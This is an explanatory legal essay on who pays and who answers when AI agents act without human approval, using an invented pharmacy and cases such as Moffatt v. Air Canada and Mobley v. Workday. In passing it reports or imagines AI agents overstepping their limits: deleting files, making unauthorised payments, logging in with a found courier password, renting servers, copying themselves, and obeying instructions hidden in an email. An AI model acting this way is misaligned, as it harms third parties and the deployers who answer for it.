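# Liability and accountability when no human approves an AI agent's actions

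## What human review does, and what an accountability gap is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions through other software, such as sending messages or making payments, to reach a goal. For example, a chatbot might draft a refund email for an employee to send, while an agent could send the email and issue the refund itself. Firms can require an employee to approve each action before the agent takes it, but increasingly they let the agent act without approval. If the agent then harms somebody, it can be hard to say who has to explain the harm, put it right or pay for it. People disagree about whether employee approval ensured that a human was responsible for every action or mostly gave the organisation someone to blame.

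The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes broad agreement that an AI agent, at a minimum, takes in input from its environment and executes actions that can affect that environment. "AI agent" is not a legal term, but the Commission treats agents as falling under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, because the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are wide enough to include them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions failures in which agents silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data.

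### The parties, and a pharmacy

The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Both terms follow the Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. One firm can be both, if it builds an agent for its own use. Supply can also involve several firms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates the company that makes the underlying general-purpose model from the company that builds an agent on it, and the two have different obligations. The reviewer is whoever checks what the agent does, normally an employee of the deployer. The injured person is whoever suffers the loss, and may be a customer, a business partner or a stranger who has no contract with anyone involved.

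Take an invented online pharmacy. It uses an agent to answer customers, manage orders and release parcels. A software company supplied the agent and built it on a third company's model. One day the agent makes three mistakes:

1. It promises a customer a 400 euro refund that the pharmacy's policy forbids.
2. It wrongly cancels a clinic's order. The clinic has to turn patients away and loses 40,000 euros of income, though nobody gets hurt and no property suffers damage.
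3. It sends a patient the wrong strength of a medicine. The patient takes it and falls ill.

In version A, a clerk spent 20 seconds on each of these actions before approving it. Version B has the same agent, mistakes and losses, but nobody approved the actions.

A clerk who spends twenty seconds on each action gets through 180 approvals an hour. Twenty seconds is probably enough for a clerk who knows the policy to notice that a refund breaks it. It is probably too little to open a prescription and compare strengths, or to find out why the agent proposed cancelling the clinic's order.

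### Checking before, during and after

Version A uses per-action approval, which means a person must accept each proposed action before the agent carries it out. People in the field usually call this a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe it as a gate, because the process produces no output without the human's contribution. They compare live monitoring to a switch, because the agent proceeds by default and a person who is watching can stop it or change what it does. The two can feel similar to the person at the screen. But if that person steps away, the system that waits for approval stops, whereas the system that only allows a few seconds for a veto carries on.

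Review after the fact comes too late to stop the action under review. A person reads the logs each day or audits them each week, and corrects how the agent behaves from then on. If the pharmacy reviewed Tuesday's log on Friday, it would be too late to help a patient who took the tablets on Thursday. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, used periodic review of this sort. For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether a person can still intervene before the action takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. The pharmacy would still be checking beforehand if it held every parcel until a pharmacist had looked through the day's orders at five o'clock.

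A person can also set limits before the agent starts, for instance by blocking refunds above 100 euros, and revise them after seeing how the agent behaves. Version B may well include such limits and lacks only a person who looks at individual actions.

The reason for dropping per-action approval is that careful review uses up the time the agent saves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the leader examined each item, she would be back to making individual decisions. The agent also declines meetings, each for a good local reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. A reviewer could study every refusal carefully and still miss this, because the harm lies in the pattern across refusals.

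### Liability, accountability and moral responsibility

Liability concerns who has to pay. Accountability concerns who has to explain what went wrong and correct it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, or at least owes the injured person an answer.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard narrow definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Consequences for the actor must be possible, though they need not follow in every case. Transparency is not enough under this definition, because publishing the agent's complete logs would not by itself give anyone the power to question the pharmacy about them.

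Liability and accountability can easily occur separately. The pharmacy's insurer might pay the patient within a month while nobody ever finds out why the agent chose the wrong strength. Or a regulator might force the pharmacy to explain itself and change its procedures while the patient gets no compensation.

Within moral responsibility, Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable, which means owing someone reasons for what happened, from being blameworthy. They argue that whoever puts an agent to work stays answerable for harm within their role even if they did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies this. He holds that people can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough.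 This seems right for the pharmacy, which chose the agent and set its limits. It fits the clerk much less well, since the clerk may not have chosen the agent or the 20 seconds.

### The four parts of the accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no one can be made to explain it, correct it or pay for it. The gap has four parts, and a legal rule that closes one may leave the others open.

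The first part is attribution, since the law may have nobody to ascribe the act to. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) points out that many forms of liability require a legally recognised defendant who did something injurious, or are much easier to prove against one. Software is not such a defendant. In the pharmacy's case it is at least clear whose agent it was, but attribution is harder when agents call on other agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets its agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one claims the one that authorised the routing. Arbel and colleagues want a way to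 tie every AI action to a human principal, but they say this is only a first step, since the law may still decide that the human owes nothing.

Outside areas of strict liability (liability without proof of fault), the injured person generally also has to show that somebody was careless. Suppose the software company tested the agent properly and the pharmacy set sensible limits, but the agent still picked the wrong strength. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute such failures to a mixture of training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that no single actor fully controls. But they also warn that when an agent deletes a company's database, calling it "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This part of the gap is therefore at least partly a problem of proof, because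 the patient has to find out which of these human decisions was careless, mostly from documents that other people hold.

A patient who proves fault may still collect little or nothing, because the responsible company may be insolvent or a contract may cap what it owes. *Humans Outside the Loop* lists contractual limits on liability among the things that distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover anything. For the 400 euro refund, a lawyer may well cost more than the claim is worth.

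Finally, there may be no one able to explain what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues note that questions such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan can be unanswerable in practice, and that the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect what drove its actions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that people, unlike most algorithms, can face questions and give reasons, although how far those reasons are rationalisations after the fact is disputed. But the clerk in version A can explain only their own approval, and the agent's reason for proposing that strength is as obscure as it is in version B.

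Baum and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with the deployer and the provider each fully answerable for the same harm. They limit this claim to cases where one person supervises one or more agents, and they leave open who must compensate whom. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The two positions are compatible, because many people can owe the patient an explanation even if no one is legally liable to compensate the patient.

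### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can play, including correcting errors, giving a decision legitimacy, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a system down and preserving a job. The three functions that matter most for responsibility are catching errors, meeting a legal condition and absorbing blame.

Catching errors is the function of human review that organisations advertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says this depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Assigning a reviewer does not guarantee any of these conditions. The clerk, for example, can detect the wrong strength only if the prescription is visible to them. Even then, they may miss the error because of automation bias (the tendency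 to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong) or what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, where people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Review can also meet a legal condition, because some legal duties depend on whether a human took part in a decision. It can do this even when it fails to catch errors. Baum and Laux point out that a person who has to click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but exercises no oversight. That person's involvement might still satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the chain. The general term is nominal oversight, which means that a person is formally in charge of review but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and treats it as a failure of organisational control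 more than of individual attention.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) shows how a reviewer can absorb blame, using an example close to the pharmacy. A medical chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not have, and the blame goes to the nurse whose job has become catching such errors. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". Per-action approval makes the reviewer especially easy to blame. In version A, nothing happens without the clerk's approval, so the clerk has approved every action that turns out badly, whether or not 20 seconds was enough to see the problem.

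### When review would count as a shield

A liability shield lowers an organisation's legal exposure more than it lowers the risk of harm. Three findings together would support the claim that human review is mainly a liability shield: organisations keep it where it catches few problems, they do not measure how well it works, and it lowers their legal exposure.

Human review can be measured. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* suggests tracking the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. A cruder test is to put known mistakes in the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk rejects. Still, a missing measurement is weak evidence on its own, because firms leave a great deal unmeasured to save money or out of habit.

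The clerk's involvement in version A may not reduce the pharmacy's exposure to liability. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness (vicarious liability), so if the clerk was careless, the patient might have a simpler claim against the pharmacy in version A than in version B. Blaming the clerk may protect a manager or the software company's reputation without saving the pharmacy any money.

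Several other explanations would put the same clerk at the same desk, and they predict different things:

- A legal mandate. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant in defence surveillance described national law, and no technical limit, as what kept humans in the loop there, and expected the law to change rapidly in an active conflict. If this is the explanation, review should end soon after the duty does.
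- Professional licensing. Where only a pharmacist may sign off a prescription medicine, review should follow the licensed acts. It would cover the medicine but would not explain why anyone approves refunds.
- Customer trust. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" increasingly serves to imply safety, much as greenwashing implies care for the environment. A firm with this reason should advertise its reviewers. It has little reason to find out what they miss.
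- Real error-catching. An interviewee from the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at the start, with their role shrinking as confidence in the system grew. A firm that thinks this way should keep count of errors, and give reviewers more time where a mistake costs more.

These can overlap. A firm that obeys a mandate also lowers its exposure, even if it would have preferred to do without the reviewer.

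Motive and effect also need separate evidence. A manager may require approval because they sincerely believe it catches mistakes, but it may catch almost none and still shield the company in court, which nobody intended. A firm may also hire a reviewer on its lawyers' advice and get someone who stops a patient from receiving the wrong medicine. Catch rates and court decisions are evidence of the effect. Evidence of motive could include internal memos, a record of what the firm did after learning that its reviewers were missing errors, or whether the firm kept paying for review after its legal benefit disappeared.

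## Agency and contract law when an AI agent acts alone

A customer who wants the 400 euros that the pharmacy's AI agent promised must first show that the promise was the pharmacy's. If an employee had made the promise, a court would apply the law of agency, which determines when one person (the agent) can commit another (the principal) to a contract with a third party. An AI agent is generally not an agent in this legal sense.

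### How a human agent binds a principal

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts often follow it, though it is not itself law. Other common-law countries have similar rules.

A pharmacy clerk has actual authority to do something if the clerk reasonably believes, from what the pharmacy has said or done, that the pharmacy wants it done. If the manager has told the clerk to grant refunds of up to 100 euros, the clerk has actual authority to grant an 80 euro refund but not a 400 euro one.

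The 400 euro refund may still bind the pharmacy through apparent authority, which depends on what the customer could see. If the pharmacy puts a clerk in charge of refunds, customers will reasonably assume that the clerk may grant them, and they cannot know about the limit. But that assumption has to come from something the pharmacy did. A delivery driver who told customers that he handled refunds would not bind the pharmacy just by saying so.

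If the clerk had no authority of either kind, the manager can still ratify the promise by deciding to honour it after learning the important facts. The law then treats the promise as authorised from the start. If the manager refuses, the clerk can be personally liable to the customer for implying an authority that did not exist. The customer therefore has somebody to sue either way, even if the clerk cannot pay much.

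### Why software does not fit

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) sets out the four elements of agency under the Restatement. The principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal can control the agent, and the agent agrees or simply does the work. The principal and agent must also be persons, which means humans, organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe duties, so software does not qualify.

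Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is unclear what would count as a reasonable belief in a language model. An AI agent also has no money to compensate a customer who wrongly relied on its authority. A comment in the Restatement therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same consequences as with any other tool.

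Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could apply agency law's rules on authority to software without making it a legal person. Contract law has mostly used a simpler approach.

### The output as the deployer's own act

The simpler approach is to treat whatever the system sends as sent by the deployer. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The drafters commented that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court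 of Justice took a similar position in a dispute over an airline's booking system, holding that the person or firm using the computer, not the computer, makes the declaration.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, but this one puts the approach most fully. Its main rules, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators, are:

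- A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it.
- The parties can agree whose act an automated action is. If they have not, it belongs to whoever "uses the system for that purpose".
- An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that the act was the user's.
- Using an automated system does not excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

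The guide lists facts that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits from the action. These point to the pharmacy far more than to the software company that built the agent. The pharmacy does not have to know about the individual action, and it keeps any claim it has against the software company.

The Model Law applies to systems that can act without "necessary" human review. UNCITRAL chose that word so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system from the definition. The same attribution rule can therefore cover the pharmacy's agent both with the clerk (version A) and without (version B).

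Attribution under the Model Law only identifies the person behind an output. Other law determines whether that person owes anything. Firms can settle some of this among themselves, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers a working draft of standard terms for doing so.

### When no human knew of the mistake

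Contract law sometimes lets a party out of a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. This rule is hard to apply when two programs make the contract and nobody on either side is watching.

That happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software designed almost entirely by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen. The software needed a starting price to run, so Boonen set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the exchange's order book was empty.

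In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own market-making program, which lost access to outside prices. The order book thinned out. The exchange's software then classed two customers who had been trading with borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now Boonen's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin, though the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

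Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed. They held that the contracts were valid because both sides had chosen to trade through programs, even though neither knew beforehand that there would be a contract or on what terms. To decide whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, the majority looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so it could only do what he had set it to do. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority saw no reason to overturn that finding. They also thought this was the wrong kind of mistake to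 void the contracts, because the customers were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

What the programmer or operator learns after the program is written also counts, up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had noticed the fault and left the software running to profit from it, B2C2 might well have lost. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Because the price was 250 times the market rate, such a trader would almost certainly have thought there had been a mistake.

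The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because nobody chooses its individual outputs the way Boonen chose 10 bitcoin. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this situation, where the algorithm can give different outputs for the same input and no human is in the loop. A court could look at what the deployer knew while the agent was running, but in version B the deployer probably knew nothing about the deal. If only actual human knowledge counted, a firm whose agent accepted an obviously mistaken price could keep the profit more easily than a firm whose clerk had seen the price and clicked "approve".

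UNCITRAL considered a rule that would have inferred a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but left the matter to judges. The Model Law does include an optional article closer to Mance's approach. Under that article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

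### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The decided case closest to the pharmacy's refund involved a few hundred dollars. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the site's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the partial refund on 17 November.

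Air Canada refused. According to Business Law Today, a representative later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also given the link. Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain the second argument. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. Many accounts attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but the passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, shows that it was the tribunal's paraphrase.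 Rivers answered that the chatbot was interactive but still just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if Moffatt had spoken to a human, because companies are routinely responsible for what their representatives tell customers.

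Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

The case is a weak precedent. In a message to a legal discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Because the claim was for negligence, a company that could prove careful testing and monitoring might win a similar case.

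### The promised refund, with and without the clerk

In version B, the pharmacy's agent sent the promise by itself, and under all these rules the promise is the pharmacy's. In version A, the clerk approved it first. The clerk had no actual authority to break the refund policy, but the promise is still the pharmacy's because the customer saw only a message from the pharmacy, sent through its own channel.

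Whether the customer can enforce the promise is a separate question, which depends more on when the agent made it than on the clerk. If the agent promised before the sale that the customer could return an expensive device for a full refund, the promise may be part of the bargain. If the promise came after the sale, a common-law court would ask what the customer gave in return, because such courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift. Dropping a genuine complaint would be enough. The customer could also sue for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, but could recover only what they lost by relying on the promise, which is nothing if they did not act on it.

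The pharmacy's best defence is that the customer must have realised something was wrong. Someone who paid 30 euros for cough medicine cannot sensibly expect 400 back, and neither can someone who spent an hour coaxing the agent into the offer. The clerk's approval makes little difference to this defence unless the customer knows about it. A message that said "approved by our refunds team" would give the customer a better reason to believe the offer.

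The law treats the clinic's cancelled order similarly. If the pharmacy contracted to deliver and did not, it is in breach, and in common-law countries the clinic usually does not have to prove that anyone was careless. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that the rule against using automation as an excuse covers failure to perform a contract. The clinic's chances of recovering the 40,000 euros depend on whether the pharmacy could have foreseen such a loss and whether its terms cap what it owes.

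### A software supplier as the employer's agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. His case rests on the US anti-discrimination statutes, which define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

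In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) go ahead on that theory. Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer's job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegation to "an automated agent versus a live human one". But not every software supplier becomes an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and excludes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

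Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Unless the supplier was liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Lin said the theory of agent liability exists to close this gap.

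She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

An agent has to be subject to the principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that the right to control is what matters, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or override a decision. This test may be too broad, because customers of almost any online service can cancel it or switch features off. Lin's question about which job the employer handed over is probably a more useful limit.

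In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability, because under California law Workday answers directly for its own conduct.

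In the latest reported ruling, in early July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot, as HR Dive notes. Lin found that an appeal at this stage would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's, in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A later win for Workday on that point would defeat the federal age claims but would not affect the agency theory. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In 2024, the court assumed Mobley's allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

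A human reviewer at the employer might help the supplier. In *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the law firm Akin reads the agency ruling as relying heavily on how automated Workday's tools were and how much they decided. If a recruiter had approved each rejection, Workday could argue more plausibly that the employers made the decisions. But Lin also counted recommending candidates as taking part in the decision, so a recruiter who simply accepted the recommendations might not help Workday much.

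### Deployers as employers

Treating the agent as a tool is enough for contract claims, because the customer only has to show whose promise it was. The patient who took the wrong strength of medicine generally has to show fault as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. Several scholars want to extend this rule to AI.

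Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), proposes treating the AI system as an agent and the human or company behind it as the principal, who would be strictly liable for the harm the system does. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour because these systems have no intentions to examine. Their central principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would treat a company as an algorithm's employer if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it.

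This would remove much of the patient's difficulty in proving the claim. The patient would only have to show that the pharmacy's agent dispensed medicine in a way that would be careless if a human had done it.

One objection is that vicarious liability requires an underlying wrong, and software cannot breach a duty because it owes none. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard answers this fairly well for work that humans also do. A court already knows how to ask whether a reasonable person filling a prescription would have checked the strength. The standard works less well for tasks that no human does, such as coordinating thousands of other agents at once, because there is no ordinary human performance to compare with the agent's.

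The other main objection concerns the "scope of employment", because employers are liable only for wrongs connected to the job. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope by pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. Suppose the pharmacy's agent, told to reduce late deliveries, finds a courier's password in an old email, logs in and moves the pharmacy's parcels ahead of everyone else's. Although nobody foresaw this, a human who did it would probably still be within the scope, because the aim was to help the pharmacy. But the test depends on the employee's purpose, and Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that AI systems have no intentions.

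One solution is to treat everything the agent does as within the scope, since it has no private business to pursue. This seems reasonable for the courier's parcels. It is harsher when the agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in an email, because the purpose behind the act is then the outsider's.

It may also be unclear which company is the employer. Under the Restatement, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done. The pharmacy sets the AI agent's tasks and limits, but a software company that updates the model may have more control over how the agent carries them out. The pharmacy could argue that the software company is an independent contractor, whose wrongs a customer is usually not liable for. Both companies could easily meet Diamantis's test of control and benefit.

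The analogy is still mainly a proposal. Legislatures can settle part of the liability question without it, as California did with AB 316, which bars defendants from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

In version A, the patient does not need the analogy if the clerk was careless, because the pharmacy is already liable for the clerk's carelessness. In version B, the patient has to prove that the pharmacy itself was negligent or bring another kind of claim.

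### Where approval changes whose act it is

For everyday contracts, then, the clerk's approval barely affects attribution. It can matter for other acts.

Sometimes a contract or statute requires a human. Under UNCITRAL's guide, an automated action can fail because the parties had agreed on human involvement. If the clinic's contract lets only a named manager cancel a standing order, the agent's cancellation has no effect in version B. It has no effect in version A either, despite the clerk's approval, unless the clerk is that manager. The order stands, so the pharmacy is in breach if it does not deliver. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not cover some formal acts, such as making a will.

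Approval also matters if the act falls outside the agent's job. Suppose the pharmacy's agent rents servers for 20,000 euros to get more computing power. The Model Law attributes the act to whoever uses the system "for that purpose", and the pharmacy could argue that it uses the agent to sell medicine, not to rent servers. But surprise alone is no defence, so the server company also has a decent argument, particularly if the pharmacy had given the agent a payment card with no limit. The outcome is uncertain, unlike in the refund case. If a clerk with authority to buy such services had approved the purchase, the pharmacy would be bound.

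Finally, some claims depend on what a person knew or intended. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a medicine is in stock when it is not, and the customer pays. The statement counts as the pharmacy's in either version, but to prove fraud the customer normally has to show that someone knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. In version A, the customer's lawyer can ask the clerk what they knew. In version B, there may be nobody who knew about the statement, unless the pharmacy had already learned that its agent invents stock levels and left it running.

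## Negligence claims and who ends up paying

In version A of the pharmacy example, the patient who fell ill can blame the clerk, who approved the wrong strength after 20 seconds. In version B nobody looked at the parcel, so the patient has to find the carelessness somewhere else. The usual claim is negligence, for which the patient must prove four things:

1. Duty: the pharmacy owed the patient reasonable care.
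2. Breach: it took less care than that.
3. Causation: the lack of care led to the harm.
4. Damage: the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

### The four elements without a reviewer

A duty of care is easy to show, because a pharmacy owes one to the people who take its medicines, whether a clerk or a program releases the order. The software company probably owes them one too, since anyone who builds an agent to release medicines can foresee that a faulty agent could make patients ill.

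Breach is where the missing clerk matters most. In version A, the patient can ask what a reasonable clerk would have done. If the clerk should have noticed the wrong strength, the pharmacy pays through vicarious liability, and the patient never has to learn how the agent works. If nobody could have noticed it in 20 seconds, the manager who set that pace may have been careless. In version B, the patient can only attack decisions that managers made before the parcel existed:

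- The decision to deploy. The pharmacy may have skipped testing the agent on its own prescriptions, or never asked the software company for error rates.
- The permissions. The agent could release prescription medicine without any check that compared the strengths. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that US federal agencies have issued guidance urging firms to give agents no more access than they need, to log what they do and to keep humans overseeing them. Such guidance doesn't bind a court, but a court can treat it as evidence of what careful firms do.
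- The decision to drop review. The pharmacy may still have records from the time when clerks approved each parcel. If they rejected 300 parcels a month for wrong strengths, the manager who ended the check knew roughly what would follow. If they rejected almost none, the pharmacy will argue that review was useless, and the patient's lawyer will answer that the clerks weren't looking.

Version B is therefore not always harder to prove. A decision to remove a check usually leaves more evidence than a clerk's lapse of attention, including emails, a budget and a record of the date, but the patient will have difficulty obtaining it.

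Common-law courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself if the defendant was in control and such accidents rarely happen without carelessness. This inference helps a patient whose pharmacist hands over the wrong pills. Whether it helps someone harmed by an AI agent is less clear, because even a well-tested agent with sensible limits will make some mistakes.

To prove causation, the patient has to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the illness. In version A, the court asks what would have happened if the clerk had read the prescription. In version B, if the complaint is that the pharmacy dropped review, the court has to decide whether a hypothetical reviewer would have caught the mistake. Measurements of how often reviewers catch errors are therefore relevant even when there was no reviewer.

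The patient's illness clearly counts as damage, but the clinic's lost income may not, so the clinic may recover much less than the patient.

### Foreseeability

A negligent party generally pays only for harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. It sorts cases by how the human and the agent worked together. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If the person and the agent planned the work together, the paper borrows the test that courts use for independent contractors, which depends on control. A third category, "autonomous drift", best fits version B.

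Courts normally require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The result depends on how generally a court describes the harm. If it is enough that the agent might send the wrong medicine, nearly every mistake by a pharmacy's agent is foreseeable, and negligence starts to resemble strict liability. If the patient must show that somebody could have predicted that this agent would confuse 5 and 50 milligrams on a badly scanned prescription, almost no mistake is foreseeable. The broad description seems right for medicines, since dispensing the wrong strength is a familiar danger. The pharmacy has a better argument that it could not have foreseen the agent logging in with a courier's password, because pharmacies have not had to worry about that before.

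That argument weakens as more incidents are published. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer with that record can hardly call the next loss of control unforeseeable. A small pharmacy that bought an agent may know none of this, and a court would judge it by what a reasonable pharmacy would know. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) proposes a central database to which deployers would have to report major failures and near misses. Firms could then no longer plead ignorance of a failure that had been reported often enough.

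### Missing records and several firms

To find the careless decision, the patient needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions it had, what it read and which tools it called. The pharmacy may delete its logs after 30 days. The software company may hold another part of the record, and the model company may have replaced the model, so nobody can run the same order through the original version again.

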